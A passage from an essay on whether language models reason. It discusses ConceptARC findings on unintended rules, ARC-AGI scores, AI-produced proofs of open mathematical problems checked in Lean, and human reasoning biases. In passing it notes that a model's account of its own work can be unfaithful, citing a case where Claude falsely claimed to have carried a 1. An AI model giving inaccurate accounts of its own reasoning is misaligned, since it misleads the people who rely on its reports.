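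Shojaee and colleagues answer that a mathematics teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method, so a student who uses software misses the point. They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow steps could write complex code. Claude's results are a small-scale counterexample, because it wrote a correct program for a procedure it could not carry out itself.

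Their comparison with the student doesn't quite fit either, because software that solves integrals supplies the method as well as the answer, whereas the models wrote the method themselves. A closer comparison would be a student who writes correct instructions for long division and then makes mistakes when dividing large numbers. We would say the student knows the method but applies it carelessly.

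However, the program is weaker evidence than the student's instructions, because many programming courses include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. A model could have recalled one without being able to work it out. To show that a model can find a method, we would need a puzzle that nobody has published a program for.

On the narrow definition, writing the program is different from carrying out the procedure, because the computer that runs the program is what applies a rule exactly to produce each of the 32,767 moves. Lawrence and Maasch could say that the model and the computer together reason about the disks. Whether the model reasoned when it wrote the program is a separate question that depends on the steps that led to the program. On the broad definition, the model and the computer together solve the puzzle, and the model alone solves the different problem of writing a program for it.

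A model can also leave some of the work to software while carrying out more of the procedure itself. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint by updating four numbers over 64 rounds. Software tools did the arithmetic. The model had to call three tools in the right order in every round, 192 calls in all, and copy the four numbers exactly from one round to the next. A single wrong digit would almost certainly have spoiled the result, yet the model could complete the procedure.

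In this case the model did repeatedly apply a rule for what to do next and with which numbers. This rule is much easier than the one for the Tower of Hanoi, because the order of the calls never changes and the model doesn't have to work out any of the results. But when a program solves the Tower of Hanoi, the computer does all of this part of the procedure.

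## Correct answers reached by unintended rules

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver knows the rules from the start, some puzzles give a few worked examples and leave the solver to find the rule. More than one rule may fit the examples, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver found. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for their rules as well as their answers. Many of the correct answers came with rules the puzzles' designers had not intended.

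### The ConceptARC study

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler variant of Chollet's ARC. Each shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People saw the grids as images, while the models received them either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

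| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |

o3 did slightly better with text than people did with images. Counting correct grids in the wrong format raises Claude's text score to 72.5 per cent.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three kinds. An intended rule captures the concept behind the puzzle, an unintended rule fits all the examples but misses the concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The next table shows how often each kind accompanied a correct answer. In these tests, the models worked from text and could also run Python, which left o3's accuracy almost unchanged at 75.6 per cent.

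| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7 per cent of people's. The figure for people is probably a little low, because the researchers were unable to classify nearly a fifth of the rules people gave. Leaving those out raises it to 9 per cent, still far below o3's. Classifying the rules took some judgement, but when four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

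### Finding the middle colour

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and one person wrote that as the rule. Claude, working from text, gave the correct answer but wrote a different rule: find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

Some invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

| Row | Middle digit | Claude's rule |
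|---|---|---|
| 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 5 8 | 5 | 8 |

In ARC's code, 2 is red, 5 is grey and 8 is cyan, but the numbering is arbitrary. If red were 9 instead of 2, the second row would become the last. A person looking at the colours would see no difference and still answer grey, while Claude's rule would give cyan.

Models often used the digits this way. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 identified the stray colour as the one with the larger digit, because that happened to be true in both examples.

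The models may not have used the rules they wrote down, since a model's account of its own work can be unfaithful. But Beger and colleagues found that o3's answer with text was the grid its stated rule would produce in 98 per cent of cases. The wrong answers also suggest that o3 used the rules it stated. The study's percentages imply that o3 answered correctly 264 of the 275 times it stated the intended rule (96 per cent), but only 76 of the 137 times it stated an unintended one (55 per cent). Unintended rules may be more common on hard puzzles, which would explain part of this gap. But most of the wrong grids were the ones the unintended rule would produce. If o3 had been using the intended rule and merely describing it oddly, it would seldom have made those mistakes.

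### What the models grasped from images

With images, the models often stated the intended rule but got the answer wrong. o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent, and for Claude 14.4 and 6.9. The gap was widest for o3 without Python. It got 5.6 per cent of the grids right, but the study's percentages imply that it stated the intended rule about 30 per cent of the time.

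The models were misreading the images. They got the size of the grid wrong, placed an object a cell too far to one side, or confused the colours. The researchers found errors of this kind in about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. A model might therefore have identified the right rule, such as removing the top and bottom shapes, and still drawn the result badly.

So accuracy overestimated how well the models grasped the concepts when they worked from text and underestimated it when they worked from images. Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, a model that applies a rule exactly to a misread grid takes a process-valid step, but the step is unsound because the evidence is false.

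### Changed numbers and conventions

Researchers had suspected for some years that models relied on incidental features of familiar problems. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this with counterfactual tasks, which keep a procedure but change a convention. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much worse in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when an irrelevant remark was added. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total.

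Beger and colleagues ran a similar check on a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits in ARC's grids with symbols such as ! and ?. On the original ARC puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17. The researchers infer that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits.

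Grids of punctuation are rare in training text and may be harder for a model to read, which might explain some of the drop. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the original puzzles when it could not use the order of the digits, so most of its success did not depend on that shortcut.

### The later ARC benchmarks

Scores on the harder versions of ARC have since risen steeply. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured-grid format. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on the hidden puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent in December 2026.

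ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take on their first attempt, and 100 per cent means matching them on every level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the private games was 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in another in September.

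In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other setup preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6. Software that returns a model's own reasoning does not supply the rules of a game, so the model still has to discover them. The headline of an article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, nevertheless credits the software. The standard setup is also no longer so hard, as Faisal reports scores of 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

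These games are a better test for shortcuts than the grid puzzles. A grid puzzle tests the solver's rule on one new grid, where an unintended rule may happen to work. In a game, every move tests the rule, and a rule that fits by coincidence will probably soon predict something that doesn't happen. Some systems check their rules explicitly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes systems that test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Zeng and colleagues have models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

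According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game. This looks much more like reasoning in the narrow sense than Claude's sorting of colour codes does. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds it vindicating because he has argued for symbolic models of this kind for nearly a decade, but he says the key question is how robust the ability is. One way to test this would be to change the colour codes in the games, as Beger and colleagues did with the grids.

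### Which failures persist

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the weaknesses researchers have reported. They call a failure fundamental if it comes from a model's architecture or training and affects many tasks. Their examples include losing track of updated information because older information interferes, and sticking to a learned pattern after the situation has changed. Other failures are limitations in a particular area, such as working out what someone else believes. Robustness failures occur when a small edit, such as rewording a question or reordering its facts, changes the answer.

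Some of this evidence is dated. On reasoning about other people's beliefs, for example, the survey covers no models newer than GPT-4o and o1-mini. It also says that even advanced models struggle to infer rules from a few examples, but the 2026 ARC results make that hard to maintain about the best systems. However, the drop in GPT-5.2's scores suggests that robustness failures lasted at least until the end of 2025.

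Models also still had difficulty considering many relationships at once in 2026. John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, describes a Harvard study that asked models to find the missing entry in grids of numbers. The most advanced models tested did well when an answer depended on few relationships, but even their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to consider more of them together. The puzzles were small, so the models failed well before they reached their limits on text length.

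### The shortcut argument

One could use the ConceptARC findings to argue that models don't reason:

1. Models often solve puzzles by rules that the designers did not intend.
2. A system that solves a puzzle by an unintended rule is not reasoning about it.
3. So, models often solve puzzles without reasoning.

Beger and colleagues say that unintended rules are not incorrect, and they conclude only that accuracy can overstate a model's ability to form humanlike abstractions.

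Premise 1 is true of the models tested, if a fifth of o3's correct answers is enough for "often". Premise 2 is weak because Claude, to arrive at its rule for the middle colour, had to find a pattern that held in every example and apply it to a new row, as someone who finds the intended rule does. The study's percentages imply that in 412 of the 480 puzzles, o3 stated a rule, intended or not, that fitted all the examples. That is evidence of finding and applying rules, even where the rules are strange.

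The rules may also seem strange partly because we picture the colours. People in the study never saw the digits, but someone given the row "2 5 8" on paper might well notice that the numbers were in order of size. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts with text, but nobody has tested this.

Premise 2 is more plausible for some shortcuts than for others. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, one of Beger's co-authors, discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture changed. He may have followed a rule, but it was about the questioner, not numbers, so he wasn't reasoning about arithmetic. The colour codes, by contrast, were part of the puzzle the models received.

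Listing separate cases is also a poor candidate for reasoning. In one puzzle, o3 matched each example's final shape to its number of coloured cells and ignored the grey template that determined the shape. Such a rule is close to Block's table of conversations, because it stores each example's result without anything the examples have in common.

Premise 2 becomes believable if we restrict it to shortcuts like these, but premise 1 then requires evidence that models often use them, and the study does not count them separately. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against humanlike abstraction than against the use of rules.

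Correct answers reached by unintended rules are more of a problem for someone who says the models reason under the broad definition, because that definition requires reliability. When o3 used an unintended rule that fitted the examples, it got the right answer only 55 per cent of the time. A model that uses such rules may do well on one test and still be unreliable on the next set of puzzles.

The choice of rule matters only when conditions change so that the two rules give different answers. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This usually works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. If a solid 3 × 3 square covers the middle of a 5 × 5 square, the lower square shows 16 of its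 25 cells, a density of 0.64, and the upper one has a density of 1.

But suppose the upper shape is a hollow 5 × 5 frame, one cell thick, lying on a 7 × 7 square. The frame has 16 cells in an area of 25, so its density is 0.64. The square has 33 of its 49 cells visible, a density of about 0.67, so applying Claude's rule would wrongly identify the frame as the bottom shape. To find out which rule a model has learned, a tester needs to include puzzles like this one, where the two rules give different answers.

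## Proofs of open mathematical problems

The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 are the strongest evidence that language models reason under the broad definition. A proof has to be right at every step, whereas an unintended rule can produce the right grid by coincidence. If the problem was open, the model also could not have memorized its solution. Judging these results requires separating the models' contributions from those of people and proof checkers.

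### From the Olympiad to an Erdős conjecture

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language without using Lean, and people graded them. Quanta Magazine quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote that even very successful mathematicians may keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives. But the setters of Olympiad problems already have a solution to each one, and they choose problems that are new to the contestants and that a talented teenager can solve in an hour or two.

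That October, OpenAI made its first claim about open problems, mistakenly announcing that a model had solved ten from Erdős's list. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains an archive of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. The broad definition doesn't count such simple retrieval as reasoning.

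The May 2026 result concerned Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, but a rescaled grid does better. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1 and gives about 8n pairs. Erdős used this idea to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

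The model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this grid with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and used class field theory, a branch of algebra, to show that suitable systems exist.

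OpenAI's staff had given a collection of Erdős problems to the model, which had no special training for this one. Bloom and other outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Will Sawin, one of these mathematicians, showed that δ can be 0.014. Judging by Bubeck's remarks to Quanta, the model worked without Lean.

### The October release and the Unique Games Conjecture

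On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). People chose about 4,000 problems, and an unreleased model produced the proofs, most of them from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42 per cent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

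The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is one of the results with a Lean proof. It concerns networks in which each point is given one of k colours, and each link has its own rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, finding one is easy. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell networks in which some colouring satisfies nearly all the links from networks in which no colouring satisfies more than a small fraction of them. It implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

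The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on Khot's conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her first reactions to the proof. She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and that it cites earlier work without explaining why it applies. She also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that the proof relies on.

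### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If a whole number near x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that contrasts his repeated, expert guidance with the single prompts that produced most of OpenAI's October results. Because Claude had this guidance, the proof is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone.

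Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that both versions passed every check.

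Rubinstein has also drafted a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of several AI models. The guide is 265 pages long but still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove, so people knew that the proof was correct before anyone could explain all of it.

### Whether these results meet the broad definition

All of these problems except the Olympiad's belong to the highest grade of novelty, because nobody knew the answer. The broad definition also requires reliability. The success rate was only 9 per cent (372 out of about 4,000), but this doesn't show unreliability, because the people who work on these problems had already failed to solve them. Problems that are new but less difficult would measure reliability better, and the Olympiad's are closer to that.

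The successes are also too varied to attribute to one trick. Finding a counterexample is often easier than proving a general statement, and several experts told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a disproof. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results. It is therefore hard to deny that the best models reason, in the broad sense, within mathematics.

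### What approximate retrieval predicts

The models could not have retrieved existing proofs of these results, because there were none. This is compatible with Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval, which places the models between pattern matching and reasoning and does not require a stored proof. He told Quanta that a model has absorbed many examples of what reasoning steps look like. In his account, it imitates those steps, "stitching together" a plausible result that someone can then verify, without having learned a general process of reasoning.

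He thinks this explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where developers can easily reward correct work. But the same rewards would help a model learning to reason exactly, so the improvement doesn't favour either hypothesis.

If language models work by approximate retrieval, their proofs should also be made from familiar parts, and the unit distance proof fits this well. Number theorists already knew all of its main tools. Bubeck himself told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". An article by the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the fact that the model worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample.

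The number theorist Arul Shankar went further than Bubeck and said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The two views are compatible if the original idea was to use these tools on a problem about points in the plane. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known tools, so we would expect a model that was reasoning to do the same.

The Unique Games proof is harder for Kambhampati to explain. If Moshkovitz is right about the code, the model did not find the central construction in the literature, even approximately. Kambhampati could answer that the model assembled the code from fragments of older ones. This may be true, but it makes the retrieval hypothesis much weaker. If a model can combine fragments from anywhere into a new construction that meets every condition the proof needs, "retrieval" no longer describes the difficult part of what it did.

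A coincidence in November can also be read either way. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture by Leslie Valiant on the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. For the matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n × n matrix grows only as a power of n. Valiant conjectured that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, while OpenAI's proof gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

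Both models succeeded at about the same time, which could be because they retrieved their proofs from much the same literature. But both companies were also trying famous problems with models of similar strength, which would explain the timing equally well. The different bounds suggest that the models were not both reproducing the same argument.

Better tests would look for cases where the two hypotheses disagree.

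| Test | If the model retrieves approximately | If the model applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a branch of mathematics out of the training text, then supply its definitions and theorems in the prompt | It makes little use of them | It can use them, though perhaps slowly |
| Change one condition of a solved problem so that the usual method fails | It often writes the usual proof anyway | It stops where the condition fails |
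| Count every proof the model presents as complete, before anyone filters them | Many look right but are wrong | Most are right |

The first test would require training a large model from scratch, so only a few companies could run it. The second resembles the altered puzzles that earlier models got wrong. The third needs only records that OpenAI already has. OpenAI published no results for about 3,600 of the problems, and the records would show whether the model replied "I could not solve this" to nearly all of them or wrote convincing but false proofs. If Kambhampati's hypothesis is right, we should expect something closer to the second outcome.

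### What Lean checked

Every step in a Lean proof is exact, as the narrow definition requires. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's proof after checking four things:

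- the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is that statement and not a similar one;
- the kernel and several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Only people could settle the first point. Researchers had already written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had examined it. Computers checked the rest, and in Rubinstein's run one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. Two of the checkers that the communities used come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

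These checks establish that the finished proof is exact, but not that Claude was exact in producing it. Lean would accept the same file even if Claude had discarded a thousand bad attempts for every good one. Claude also need not have produced every small step, because Lean's users often write a single command, such as one that simplifies an equation, and the software works out the steps.

### How much trial and error can explain

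Suppose someone has divided a proof into 1,000 lemmas, or intermediate results, and a model proves each lemma correctly on one try in ten. If the proof checker Lean checks every try, the model will need about ten tries per lemma, or 10,000 in all, to produce a correct proof. If nobody checks the lemmas until the end, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. To have even a 10 per cent chance, the model would have to prove each lemma correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time.

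So a proof that a model wrote without a checker is better evidence about the model than one it wrote with Lean's help. For the narrow definition, the unit distance proof is therefore the more useful evidence, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem. An earlier set of results, from August 2026, falls in between. OpenAI used a version of its model Astra on ten problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model first found the arguments, people then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model translated each argument into Lean last. Lean could have exposed mistakes at that stage, but it didn't guide the search.

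A model without Lean can still try many ideas in its chain of thought and drop the ones that fail, but it has to tell good steps from bad ones itself. If it does so reliably over a long proof, it must be sensitive to whether a step follows, though it might judge this by a trained sense of what looks right instead of by applying a rule.

Trial and error can't be blind either, even with Lean. Lean rejects false steps but not pointless ones, so it can't supply the plan that divides a proof into lemmas. Ten plausible moves at each of 100 stages would give 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI's model used between 1 and 20 million tokens per result in October. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that allows at most 2,000 attempts per result, so the model must have been very good at choosing what to try.

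Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a different result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that result, and another member of staff worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean.

### The sign error

A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after its October release. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction.

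One wrong sign can invalidate a long proof. Suppose an argument requires x² − 6x + 8 to be positive for every x. The author mistakenly rewrites it as (x − 3)² + 1, which is always positive, and builds ten pages on that. The correct form is (x − 3)² − 1, which equals −1 when x is 3. Even if the ten pages contain no other mistake, the conclusion has no support. Lean would have rejected the line with the wrong sign.

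The same model produced the withdrawn manuscripts and the proofs that stand, and nothing suggests that it worked differently on them. Its process therefore sometimes produces an invalid step, and the model did not catch this one before OpenAI published the result. A valid proof from this model doesn't show that it followed a method that excludes mistakes. Every step may have come from an exact rule, or a less exact process may have happened to produce a valid proof.

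Checking the proofs makes this harder to see, because the checked ones are all exact no matter how the model works. OpenAI's notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for new mathematics. In November, Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. This is a good reason to trust Lean, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

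The error is also compatible with rule-following, since Broome's account and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's both allow for slips. The faulty step fails Lawrence and Maasch's stricter test, but the two manuscripts that depend on the first could pass it. If the model applied its rules exactly to a construction it took from the first manuscript, its steps in those two were process-valid, and their results were unsound only because the construction was wrong.

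### Guessing first and proving afterwards

Mathematicians rarely find a proof in the order in which they write it down. Riemann wrote in 1859 that his hypothesis was "very probable". He had made a few "fleeting vain attempts" to prove it, then set the problem aside because he didn't need a proof for his immediate purpose. He had good reasons for his guess but did not derive it by exact steps.

Suppose a mathematician guesses a lemma because it resembles one she knows, then proves it on her fifth attempt. We would still consider her proof just as much a piece of reasoning, even though it began with a guess. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from how they support it (the context of justification). Lawrence and Maasch can also account for her guess by attributing it to their rule selector.

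If trial and error doesn't count against the mathematician, it shouldn't count against a model. Under the narrow definition, whether either of them reasons depends on who then checks that each line of the proof follows. The mathematician checks her fifth attempt herself, line by line. Suppose she couldn't, and instead handed every attempt to a colleague who said only "right" or "wrong", until the colleague accepted one. Her contribution would still be valuable, because good guesses are rare, but under the narrow definition her colleague would have done the reasoning.

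A model that works with Lean might check its steps as it writes them and use Lean only to confirm them, or it might rely on Lean to find out which of its guesses are right. The finished file would look the same either way. Nothing outside the model checked the unit distance proof until it was complete, so any exact checking before then must have happened inside the model or in its unpublished chain of thought.

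## Whether people meet the narrow definition

People guess, lose concentration and forget to carry the 1, so a definition of reasoning that requires exactness might exclude them as well as language models. This suggests an argument from parity:

1. People reason.
2. People often fail to apply rules exactly.
3. So reasoning does not require applying rules exactly.
4. So a language model's errors do not show that it isn't reasoning.

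Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people, like language models, are sensitive to irrelevant details. Critics often take this sensitivity in models as evidence that the models aren't really reasoning, but Studdiford and Lupyan think it would be dubious to conclude the same about people.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. People sleep and are often awake, but sleeping still requires not being awake. In the same way, people might reason only when they apply a rule exactly, and do something else the rest of the time. Supporting the third claim requires cases in which someone reasons while applying a rule inexactly.

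### Four cards

The best-known evidence of human failure in logic comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

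The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right. The most common choices were A and 4 (46 per cent) and A alone (33 per cent). The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number on its back.

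People do much better with a familiar social rule. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being a police officer looking for underage drinkers in a bar. If the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. According to Nautilus, about three-quarters of people solved this version, although its logical form is the same.

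Someone who gives a wrong answer may still have applied a rule exactly. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the rule is that a card with a vowel does not have an even number on the back, people still tend to choose A and 4, which is now correct. Psychologists call this matching bias. Many people seem to follow a simpler rule, "turn over the cards that the statement mentions". Anyone who did so consistently would be taking process-valid steps by Lawrence and Maasch's definition, like the system that affirms the consequent.

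The contrast with the bar is better evidence for claim 2. Someone with a general rule for testing conditionals should do as well with vowels as with beer. But people may have a separate rule for obligations, such as "look for anyone who might be cheating", and apply that exactly. So the selection task shows that most people don't reliably apply the general rules of logic, but not whether they apply narrower ones.

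### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people can judge an argument's validity without being swayed by its conclusion. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give example arguments from that study's first experiment and report how often people accepted each kind as valid.

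| Argument | Valid | Believable conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 46% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 92% |
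| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference to whether people accepted the argument. When it was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments nearly six times as often as invalid ones, so they were not ignoring logic. Trippas and colleagues also analysed 22 studies with a total of 993 participants and found that a believable conclusion made people more willing to answer "valid" but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

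The parity argument relies on cases like these. Whether a conclusion followed affected the participants' answers, which suggests that they were reasoning. But their beliefs also affected their answers, so they weren't applying a rule of logic exactly.

### Asking people how they did it

We can't find out whether people follow rules just by asking them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than by observing what went on in their minds.

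So Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 doesn't show that it wasn't reasoning. But the stocking experiment also weakens the case that people follow rules, because someone who sincerely reports having applied modus ponens may also be giving a plausible theory of how they reached their answer.

### Theories of human reasoning

Psychologists disagree about whether formal rules play any part in human reasoning. According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason without such rules, by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true in it. Take the argument "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; so all roses are flowers." We easily imagine a garden where the roses are among the flowers, and there the conclusion is true. To see that the argument is invalid, we have to imagine a garden where roses have petals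 but are not flowers. People tend to look for such a counterexample only when they find the conclusion hard to believe.

That would explain why only 4 per cent of untrained participants and 10 per cent of trained ones answered correctly in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, which used the same argument with "fade" in place of "have petals".

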